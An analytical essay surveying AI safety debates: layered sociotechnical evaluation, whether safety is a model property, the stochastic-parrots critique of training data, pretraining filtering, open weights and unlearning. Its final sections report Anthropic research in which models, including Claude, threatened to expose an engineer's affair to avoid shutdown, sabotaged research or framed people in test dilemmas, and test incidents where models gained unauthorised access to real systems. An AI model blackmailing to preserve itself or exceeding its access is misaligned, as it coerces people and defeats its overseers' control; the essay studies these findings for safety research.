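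Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The capability layer covers the model and its technical components in isolation. At the benefits office, testers would count how many draft letters misapply the rules. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, so testers would give caseworkers real drafts and count the mistakes they miss. The systemic impact layer covers effects on the institutions and society around the system. A year later, the office would check whether fewer eligible tenants were getting help, perhaps because people had stopped applying.

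Weidinger and colleagues keep model testing as the first layer, which they call capability, and add two more layers to cover what it leaves out. Their scheme is easier to reconcile with ordinary AI research than the claim that a model's safety is meaningless, and it makes that claim testable. If results at the capability layer reliably predicted results at the other two, testing the model would be enough. Evidence on whether they do comes from incident studies and user trials.

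### Errors that reviewers miss

A calculation with invented figures shows what the whole-system claim depends on. Suppose the benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, the chatbot makes a serious error in 2 per cent of them, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of those errors.

errors that reach claimants = claims × error rate × share of errors missed = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10

Without reviewers, all 200 errors would get through. If the office buys a better model that makes half as many errors, both figures halve.

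| Model's error rate | Reviewers catch 95 per cent | No reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 10 errors reach claimants | 200 |
| 1 per cent | 5 | 100 |

Here, reviewers cut the harm twentyfold, while the better model only halves it. But the better model halves it with or without reviewers. If the real world worked like this, anyone could call the better model safer without knowing anything about the office, and Leveson's valve would be a poor comparison. The strong version of the whole-system view therefore holds only if the factors affect one another. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, get a very small number and then ignore the risk.

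The factors are likely to interact. Suppose half of the 200 errors are obvious, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person, and reviewers catch 99 of those 100. The other 100 are fluent letters that misapply a rule, and reviewers catch 91. In total, 10 errors get through, as before. If the better model eliminates all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, its error rate falls by half, but 9 errors reach claimants instead of the predicted 5.

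Reviewers may also become less careful. They met an error in every 50 letters with the old model and meet one in every 100 with the new one. If they relax and catch only 85 per cent, 15 errors get through, more than with the old model. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, the number would be the same as before. Kroll and colleagues consider people generally ineffective as a backup for automation, because those who are not actively in control grow complacent and lose track of what is happening. Leveson describes a mechanical parallel, a pressure tank strengthened so that it ruptures less often. Any rupture may then occur at a higher pressure and cause more damage.

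A better model could also help the reviewers. They would have fewer errors to correct and so more time for each letter, and the model might flag its low-confidence claims. The error rate alone doesn't show which effect would be larger, so the office would have to measure the model and the reviewers together.

Leveson is wary of all such calculations. She argues that engineers who understood a design error well enough to give it a probability would do better to remove it. This is convincing for the lander, because once the engineers knew about the false signals they could have changed the software. It is less convincing for a language model, because its developer may know that 2 per cent of its letters are wrong and have no way to bring that figure to zero. The benefits office therefore needs an estimate of the remaining errors as well as a list of scenarios.

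Relying on reviewers also affects who gets blamed. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a medical chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not have, and the nurse who now has the job of checking its advice gets the blame for missing the mistake. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person who is held responsible for a failure of the larger system.

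### Purposes the model cannot see

A criminal who uses a chatbot has every reason to hide the purpose. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, point out that a phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. A model could reliably avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also make it useless for legitimate marketing.

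Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. A would-be bioterrorist mostly needs to ask about general biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise a true news story accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A model could have produced such misleading content without writing a false sentence.

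Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should sit where attacks arrive. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company that runs a model can also review an account's history, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's intentions than one does. They would still have experts try to misuse models before release, but mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, since a developer gains little from showing that its own product is useful to attackers.

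The argument is narrower than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and expect their reasoning to apply "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. At first they included intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject agreed. They moved the example but still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nudity, because the burden on innocent users is tolerable, whereas the burden of blocking all emails would not be.

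That correction weakens the general claim. A safeguard inside the model is usually possible even when context is missing, but it will block innocent requests that look like harmful ones, so its value depends on how many of those there are. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen, so refusing everyone may be worthwhile. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, has similarly replied that safety is sometimes a property of the model. Missing context can also be less of a problem with agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake web page and collects the passwords has most of the context that a simple email-writer lacks, unless the attacker splits the job between several accounts.

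The recommended comparison with existing risks also has to be repeated as models improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but AI systems have since become much better at attacking software.

### How far "safety" should stretch

Researchers disagree about whether a wrongful refusal at the benefits office, which injures nobody directly, is a matter of safety. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), system safety has for decades dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. Several organisations and scholars now want it to cover systemic harms too, including the British AI Safety Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body in London) and the American scholar Alondra Nelson, writing with the philosopher Seth Lazar. Systemic harms are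 widespread damage to communities and institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York would extend the term "safety" to psychological harm but no further. Safety engineers judge a risk by how likely and how severe the harm is. Systemic harms build up slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so they doubt that existing methods can estimate the likelihood or severity of these harms. They also fear that the word would lose its meaning under a broader definition. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from a 2023 summit on AI safety had stretched it to "pretty much all values under the sun".

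The York researchers argue that psychological harm is easier to handle because clinicians already have ways to measure distress and lawmakers have set a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological". They adapt an engineering tool, the bow-tie diagram, to a chatbot that produces abusive messages. The abuse goes in the middle. Its causes are on the left, with measures to prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. The consequences for users are on the right, with measures to limit them, such as a cap on how much each person can use the chatbot.

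Two of the same researchers, Fearnley and Habli (2025), describe the trend without taking sides in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the way words such as "bullying" and "trauma" gradually widen in meaning. A concept creeps horizontally when it takes in new kinds of harm and vertically when it takes in milder ones. Fearnley and Habli classify both systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction as horizontal creep, and emotional wellbeing as vertical creep. By that standard, *Risk of What?* contributes to the creep, because its definition of psychological harm includes frustration and sadness. A system that causes these feelings can still be safe, though, if the risk is acceptable.

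Fearnley and Habli see a wider meaning of "safety" as useful because it leads assessors to consider more of what can go wrong and makes developers state which harms they have dealt with. But it has also set researchers against one another and made it easier to present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, people can no longer use the word to guide their work.

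Leveson's definitions are less tied to physical harm than this debate suggests. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas includes leaked information and dissatisfied customers among its example losses, and it allows stakeholders to add any loss they find unacceptable. A more useful limit may be to include only harms for which someone can state a constraint, name who enforces it and say what feedback would reveal a breach. Wrongful refusals meet this test. Discrimination in the office's decisions also meets it, because managers can compare error rates between groups of claimants, although the York researchers list discrimination among the systemic harms they would leave out. A general decline of trust in government fails the test because nobody at the office controls it.

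The test's results also don't match the sides in the dispute over extreme risks. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, partly because they think such questions distract from the systems already in use. But *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies Leveson's method to one of those questions and derives hazards and constraints of the same form as those for an aircraft's brakes.

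## The stochastic-parrots critique: harms that begin in training data

Bender and colleagues start with the text that a model learns from and trace its effects forward to the people who get hurt, whereas a system-safety engineer at the benefits office would start from the losses that claimants might suffer and work back to the causes. They argue that some groups write far more of the web than others, and that crawling and filtering widen the gap. A model trained on the result repeats the prejudices in it. Readers then assume that somebody meant what the model's fluent text says, and act on it. The evidence for these steps varies a good deal in quality.

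The paper was famous before it was published. In *Emily M. Bender*, an interview with Weights & Biases, Bender explains that it grew out of efforts by Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their team to get Google's engineers to adopt better practices. According to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Gebru tweeted on 2 December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned. It dismissed Mitchell the following February, citing breaches of its code of conduct, and she appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides for a 2022 talk, Bender also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as contributors, though they are not on the published author list.

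### Whose words reach the training set

Young people and people in rich countries are over-represented online, and the sites that developers have favoured for training data are even more skewed. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. The Wikipedia figure is better evidence, because Reddit's users mostly chose the pages in GPT-2's training data rather than writing them.

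Some people who start writing online are driven off. The researcher Jones documented several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left open the accounts that had sent them. Those who reported harassment included victims of domestic abuse, immigrants, trans people and disabled people. When harassed users leave, those who remain shape the site to suit themselves, which makes it less inviting to people like those who left. Jones's cases don't show how often people are driven off in this way.

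People who leave the big platforms may set up their own sites, but a crawler finds pages by following links and may never reach a site that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers in Britain and the United States who write about age discrimination, which some of them would rather not discuss on those platforms. The claim that crawlers tend to miss such blogs is plausible, but it is an inference, since the paper gives no count of the blogs in any training set.

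Developers then filter the pages the crawler collects. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used GPT-2's training data as its standard, so the tastes of Reddit's users influenced the selection a second time. The filter reportedly removed unintelligible pages well, but nobody measured what else it removed. Google trained Switch-C, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a collection that had been through a cruder filter, which discarded every page containing any of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of the words concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs or terms used by white supremacists. The list catches pornography and some hate speech, but it also includes "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man. The filter would therefore exclude a page that gay men had written for one another if it used the word once, but keep a page that expressed contempt for them in polite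 language.

Small losses at each stage add up to a large one. Suppose two equally large groups could each contribute the same amount of text, but one group's text is only 80 per cent as likely as the other's to get through each of the four stages (getting online, staying there, being crawled and surviving the filter):

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The disadvantaged group would end up with 41 pages for every 100 from the other group, or 29 per cent of the total. This result requires every stage to favour the same group. Bender and colleagues think every stage does, and conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the population. They cite no measurement of this, and the word list must reduce the effect somewhat, since it includes "white power". Their more modest conclusion, that a dataset can be enormous without being representative,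 needs much less evidence and is hard to dispute.

### Old text and unread text

Training data also goes out of date. The paper uses the term "value lock" for the risk that technology built on a language model will keep older, less inclusive views in use. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, and did so sooner. They also wrote or updated articles about earlier deaths, connecting events that had previously looked separate. A model trained before these changes would have learned the older account. Even new text may contain little about movements that journalists ignore, and news outlets tend to cover violent protests rather than peaceful ones.

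In 2021 Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. This part of the argument is now dated, because the leading developers release new models several times a year and a chatbot with a search tool can look up the day's news. But each new model is still trained on decades of accumulated text, and only a small part of that text reflects a recent change in how people talk about a subject.

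"Documentation debt" is a more lasting problem. Developers incur it when they assemble a dataset without recording what is in it and let it grow too large to document afterwards. At six bytes a word, GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text is roughly 95 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,200 years to read it all.

A random sample of 10,000 pages would show a dataset's main languages and subjects but could easily miss rare content. If one page in a million contains somebody's medical history, the sample has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a page. When a model trained on undocumented data does harm, the people affected have little hope of tracing the cause or holding anyone to account.

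### From the data to the reader

A model can exaggerate the patterns in its training data as well as copy them. Suppose that in 70 per cent of the relevant passages, the next word after a mention of an unnamed doctor is "he". Training pushes the model towards giving "he" a probability of 0.7, because any other figure would raise the average penalty. If the software picks words at random according to these probabilities, about 70 per cent of the doctors in its output will be men, but if it always picks the most likely word, all of them will be men.

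By 2021 researchers had measured stereotyped associations in several models and had obtained toxic sentences from harmless prompts. In one case, BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words. Researchers could point to a likely source in texts about mental illness, which mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often.

Bender and colleagues value auditing a finished model so that its problems can be corrected, but they do not think audits can find every problem. Automated scoring has biases of its own, and one widely used scorer rates sentences as more toxic if they mention a marginalised group. Auditors have to know which groups to check, and most start from categories in American law, such as race and gender, which may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. People also disagree about some of the standards. Men and women differ considerably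 in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any automatic definition of it will conflict with some people's views.

The step from output to harm depends on how people read. Readers understand a text partly by working out what its writer believes and wants, even when the writer is a stranger. They do the same with a model's output, although no person wrote it. When two researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt about a Russian mercenary group, it continued with a biography of the group's leader that listed a year of birth, a seat in parliament and a series of military commands. The biography reads like an encyclopedia entry, but it has no editors who must answer for its mistakes. This step requires only that readers assume an accountable author where there is none, so the dispute over whether a model can mean anything by its text is separate.

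ChatGPT changed the form of this mistake. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, Bender recalls that most language models in 2020 were still components of larger systems such as speech recognisers, where the information came from the person speaking. She and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" writing about synthetic text because they doubted that people would want much of it. People now go to chatbots for information, knowing that a machine will answer, so they are more likely to assume that the answer is reliable than to mistake it for a person's words.

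Some of this output ends up on the web, where the next crawler will find it. Suppose 70 per cent of the doctors in existing web text are men, and a model raises the figure to 80 per cent in what it writes. If a fifth of the next training set is that model's output, the new figure is:

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72 per cent

If half of the training set is synthetic, the figure is 75 per cent. So the effect is modest at first, but it can build up over successive models. It could also reverse if developers managed to make a model's output less biased than the web.

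### What the harms are

Stereotypes can be too subtle for a word filter to catch. A text may treat a woman doctor as an exception, refer to "both genders" as if nobody were non-binary, or call a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum". Such text causes representational harm, which is harm done by how a group is portrayed. It insults readers who belong to the group, and it may confirm other readers' prejudices and lead them to discriminate. Openly abusive output has the same effects more severely, and can also damage the reputation of whoever appears to be its source.

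Biased classifiers can do harm even if nobody reads any model-generated text. For example, if an employer sorts job applications with a language model that has learned to associate disability with negative words, the model may give a lower score to an applicant who mentions playing wheelchair basketball. This is an allocational harm, because the applicant unfairly loses the chance of a job. Bender and colleagues consider such cases especially pernicious because neither the user nor the person being judged can see what has happened.

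Other harms come from people who want the bad output. The researchers who asked GPT-3 about mercenaries also showed that it could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could cheaply fill a message board with such posts, making newcomers think they had found many like-minded people. According to the paper, the worst of the harm would probably fall on the victims of any violence the recruits then commit.

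Models can also leak personal data by repeating parts of their training text. Researchers had already extracted personal details from a language model this way. Much of the information was already public, but a model gives people another way to find it. For example, a chatbot might supply on request a telephone number from an old club newsletter that few people would otherwise come across.

### An arrest over a greeting

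In the paper's most concrete case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, which machine translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Bender and colleagues use the case to show how fluency hides errors. A garbled translation would have warned the police of a mistake, but this one looked like a real threat. Bender and colleagues expected larger models to make the problem worse, because a long and coherent passage would contain fewer signs of a mistake. Larger models may also make fewer mistakes, so the overall effect is uncertain.

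The case is an imperfect example of harm that begins in training data. The man meant something by his post, and the paper does not attribute the mistranslation to prejudice in the data. The mistranslation led to an arrest because of how the police used it. A friend who saw the same translation on Facebook would probably just have been puzzled, and an officer who could read the original Arabic would have spotted the error at once.

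In the 2024 interview, Bender describes a way of using translation software that might have prevented the arrest. Translation is a well-defined task, so users can test the software on the languages and kinds of document that matter to them. The police could have tested it on short, informal posts in Arabic. Nobody could test general-purpose chatbots, which Gebru calls "everything machines", on everything they might be asked to do. Bender thinks machine translation works best for finding documents that deserve a proper translation, and wants the software to show users how uncertain its translations are. Police who followed this advice would have called a translator when they saw the alarming translation.

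The critique is therefore partly about deployment. In 2021 Bender and colleagues held that nobody can judge whether a model's output is appropriate without considering a particular social context. System-safety engineers believe something close to this, but the employer's classifier shows why data still matters. A translator can catch a bad translation by reading one post, but a recruiter who reads one rejected application will see nothing wrong. To find the bias, someone would have to compare the scores of many applicants and know which groups to compare. The case for taking care with the training data is stronger when errors are harder to see in use.

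### How much depends on size

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the paper's content but thought the question in its title, whether language models can be too big, was the wrong one. A small model trained on bad data may be just as racist or sexist and just as hard to interpret. Goldberg worried that a debate about size would lead people to regard small models as safe. When Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the dataset, Goldberg answered that the paper had shown only that a large dataset does not guarantee quality, not that a large dataset is bad.

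Goldberg is right about the harms that come from prejudice in the data. Word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers and are far simpler than GPT-3, carry many of the same associations. But Goldberg goes too far in claiming that "not a single criticism or concern in the paper" is about model size. The study of personal data that the paper cites found that larger models leak more than smaller ones. In a comment under Goldberg's post, a reader signing as Mark adds that large models are harder to study. A researcher might figure out how a 100-parameter model works by trying every possibility, while the largest models need several specialised chips just to run.

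| Concern | Does it grow with size? |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes, abuse and biased classification | Not necessarily, since small models learn them from the same text |
| Leaked personal data | Yes, with the number of parameters |
| Undocumented data | Yes, with the size of the dataset, unless the budget for documentation grows too |
| Fluent text that hides its errors | Partly, since the older and simpler models could not stay coherent for long |
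| Energy and money | Usually, though some large models are more efficient than smaller ones |

The environmental argument is mostly about computation. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure includes an automated search for the best design, so it is much higher than for an ordinary training run. The researchers who made the estimate also calculated that such a search cost $150,000 in computing for each improvement of 0.1 on a standard translation-quality scale. Bender and colleagues are mainly concerned with fairness. They ask whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may submerge, should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi.

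The paper does answer the question in its title for datasets, although Goldberg also complains that it never does. It advises developers to set a documentation budget at the start and to collect only as much text as they can document within it. If documenting a source properly costs £20 and the budget is £200,000, a dataset with more than 10,000 sources is too big. A developer could raise the limit by spending more or finding a cheaper method, so the rule allows large datasets as long as they are properly documented.

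### Care before anyone builds

The other remedies also come early in a project, because researchers find it harder to change their approach once they have committed to an idea. Bender and colleagues want developers to choose what goes into a dataset instead of taking everything and trying to remove the worst of it. Developers should document why they chose that data, which uses the model suits and who might be harmed by its errors. They cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but Bender and colleagues argue that studying the likely ones is still worthwhile.

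One suggested exercise is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works backwards to explain how. A team building a translation service might imagine a wrongful arrest and realise that police officers could read its output without being able to read the original. It could then display the original text beside the translation, or add a warning to uncertain translations.

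A team of only engineers might never think of the police, so the paper also recommends value-sensitive design, a set of methods for identifying the people a technology will affect and finding out what matters to them. These people include some who never use the technology, such as the man who wrote the post. Designers might write scenarios about future use or consult a panel of people with relevant personal experience. The paper offers no evidence that these exercises have prevented harm in language technology, and they are of little use if the company is free to ignore the results.

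Choosing the data also means choosing whose standards to apply. Goldberg reads the paper as demanding models that never produce slurs or stereotypes, and calls this a one-sided political view. A model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise abuse, and a historian studying old newspapers needs a model that reflects how people really wrote. On this view, it is often better to restrict the application than the model. Several readers replied that the paper describes what may go wrong without prescribing how every model should behave. The paper's discussion of the 400-word list supports them, because it objects to removing pages in which people reclaim slurs. Goldberg is still right that someone has to decide what a well-chosen dataset contains, and people will disagree about it.

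Better language models have improved speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people. Bender and colleagues also ask whether developers could preserve such benefits while making synthetic text detectable, perhaps with a watermark. In one later design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before choosing each word, then slightly favours words from one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7, so a text with 130 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

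A watermark of this kind would let people building later datasets exclude synthetic text, which would weaken the feedback loop. But rewording a text can remove the watermark, and an extremist group running its own copy of a model can turn it off. The watermark also would not have helped the man who wrote "good morning", because the police already knew that a machine had translated his post.

Less than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, the paper called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". It said developers of systems that convincingly imitate people should not only label them but also understand their effects on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

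### The workers and writers the paper left out

Bender has since named two things that the 2021 paper missed, one of which is where the data came from. The paper argued that datasets had become too large to inspect. In the 2024 interview, Bender added that they had also become too large to obtain with permission, so developers "basically have to steal" the material. Companies dispute that description, but a developer whose dataset is too large for it to list the authors cannot ask them for permission or pay them.

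The other omission is the labour of the people who label data. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, revealed how OpenAI had used outsourced workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. A later article in TIME describes the work of one of them, Richard Mathenge. He and dozens of colleagues at the outsourcing company Sama spent months reading and classifying hate speech and descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT would learn not to repeat such material. The work harmed their wellbeing.

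This applies to the paper's own remedies as well as to OpenAI's. Curating web text carefully would also require people to look at the worst of it, and the documentation budget would have to cover decent pay and support for them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" could have raised the issue in 2021, since, as Bender acknowledges, computational linguists had by then been writing about the exploitation of online pieceworkers for a decade.

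Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid Kenyan workers still train AI systems, moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots, and that the Data Labelers Association is fighting for better treatment. In an interview with the Kurdish outlet Gulan (2026), Bender includes workers' right to organise, privacy and environmental protection among the rights that regulators should defend. Bender also asks regulators to protect the supply of information from synthetic media and to strengthen ways of authenticating text and images, which is also within the scope of Britain's systemic safety grants.

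## The view that safety should be built into the model

Suppose the company behind the clinic's chatbot discovers that its model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. If the company retrains the model, the letters improve at this clinic and everywhere else that uses it. If the company instead leaves the problem to the firms that build on the model, and there are 5,000 of them, each firm has to make its own fix. If only a third do, more than 3,300 products will keep making the mistake.

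Many of those firms lack the expertise to fix the problem well. A clinic with a dozen staff has nobody who knows how to test a language model. Other deployers have the skill but no motive. For example, an app that earns money from long conversations would lose revenue by ending them when a user becomes distressed. The developer has specialists and can see how its model fails across many products. It also has commercial motives, which is an argument for legal duties like those the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most capable models.

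The case for building safety into the model is stronger for agents. The analysts at the benefits office could diagram every command on one page, but an agent with access to a company's email, files and payments may take thousands of actions a day, in combinations that nobody diagrammed. Reviewers cannot check them all, so much of the system's safety depends on how the model behaves in situations its deployer never considered.

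Some abilities are also dangerous in almost any hands. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and one in ten million, or 100 people, would use detailed instructions for growing a deadly virus to start an epidemic. A single success could outweigh the good from all the legitimate uses of those instructions. Email scanners can stop phishing messages before they reach victims, but the public has little protection against a released virus. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of model-level safety, replied in 2024 that the hard parts are obtaining materials and culturing cells, though they accepted that AI might help with those too.

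### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment context, a modest claim that O'Keefe called the "boring bottom line". O'Keefe added that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful.

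Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some safety work belongs in the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* they write that aligning models is not useless, and they count the output of memorised copyrighted text among the problems that a model's developer should deal with. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is bad legal or medical advice, so by their account the confusion over milligrams would be a model problem. They disagree with O'Keefe about where to look first, holding that defences against misuse must mainly sit outside the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

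A reasonable way to decide where a safeguard belongs is to ask who can recognise the danger and who can act on it. An email scanner can check where a link leads, which the model that wrote the email cannot do. If a model confuses units, only its developer can correct the error in every product at once. Most of the danger in a request to make a virus more contagious is evident from the request itself, which the model receives first.

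Another argument for building safety into the model is that defences outside it, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Realistic fake photographs, for example, force everyone to change how they judge whether a picture is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of that burden, but see no legal tool to make them. They also suggest that people believe in model-level safety because it would be convenient, since companies could be confident about what to release and courts would know whom to hold liable. A convenient belief can still be true, and the burden on everyone else is a good reason to stop a problem at its source where possible.

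### The main tools

Developers can act before training by filtering the pretraining data. A classifier reads each page and discards those that contain, for example, methods for making a virus more dangerous. Suppose a collection of a billion pages includes 10,000 such pages, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly discards one harmless page in 1,000. It removes 9,900 dangerous pages and about a million harmless ones. The same rate of false alarms made the intrusion detector unworkable because staff had to investigate each alarm, but nobody has to check the discarded pages, and the model loses only 0.1 per cent of its text.

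However, most of the harmless pages lost to filtering will come from neighbouring subjects such as vaccine research, much as the 400-word list removed pages that gay men had written for one another. Filtering also suits only rare, specialised knowledge. A developer cannot filter out the ability to write a persuasive email, and a model that has learned to repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack software.

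After pretraining, developers can train the model on written principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Researchers either have a model write answers that follow the document and train on those answers, or reward answers that follow it.

The narrowest form of this training teaches the model to refuse forbidden requests. It learns from many examples of these, along with harmless requests that it should accept. It will still accept some forbidden requests and decline some harmless ones, so providers often add separate software that checks requests and answers. They can also suspend users who keep asking for forbidden help.

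Finally, developers and outside experts test for dangerous abilities before release. They may switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do if those safeguards failed. Even when only the model is being tested, the test environment must be secure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them access to the internet.

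### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the parameters that pretraining and post-training produce. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, where the developer cannot apply its filters, review the user's history or suspend an account. The user can also train the model a little further to remove its refusals. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability through testing, the developer cannot recall the copies.

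Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to monitor requests as a notable advantage of closed models, which run only on the provider's computers. They would require anyone who hosts a model, whether or not its weights are public, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Such a rule could cover a company that rents out access to a downloaded model, but not a criminal who runs one at home.

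Filtering the pretraining data still works after a model is published, because the model never learned from the removed material. A user who wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to find the material and either train the model on it or paste it into each request, and someone who already has the material needs the model less.

Removing knowledge from a finished model has proved harder. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget certain material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, comparing individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, before and after the training. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. That may be safe enough when the model stays on the provider's own computers, but if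 the model is published, an attacker can examine its weights at leisure and try to recover the knowledge.

Anthropic lists research on modular pretraining, a method between the two. It confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to particular modules of a model, which the operator can switch on or off. A provider might switch on the virology module for a hospital laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. A developer who wanted to publish the weights could presumably leave the module out.

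The argument about weights depends on how much misuse the model's own safeguards were preventing. If most defences belong outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, publishing the weights may make little difference. But in 2024 they judged that it made a substantial difference for intimate images made without the subject's consent, so even on their view the effect varies with the type of misuse.

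### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so building safety into the model depends on good behaviour generalising from the training situations to new ones. A model that behaves well only in situations like its training examples would offer little protection in unforeseen settings, where this approach is supposed to have its advantage.

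The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reads a company's email and learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude did this and which kinds of training would stop it.

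The researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. They first trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

They then changed the answers in the training examples by generating them with a hidden instruction, which told the model to think about its ethical obligations and work within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these examples also behaved well, but it was more likely to explain why. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

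In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and they ask the AI for advice. The AI gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. These conversations look quite unlike the test because the AI uses no tools and faces no threat to itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
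|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 per cent |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15 per cent |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3 per cent |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1 per cent |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1 per cent |

The advice conversations matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

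The most important difference appeared in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, where the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like dilemmas is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

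The researchers attribute the misbehavior to the pretraining data. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that when the model was given an agent's task, it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. The problem seems to come from text about machines, whereas Bender and colleagues worried about what models absorb from web text about people.

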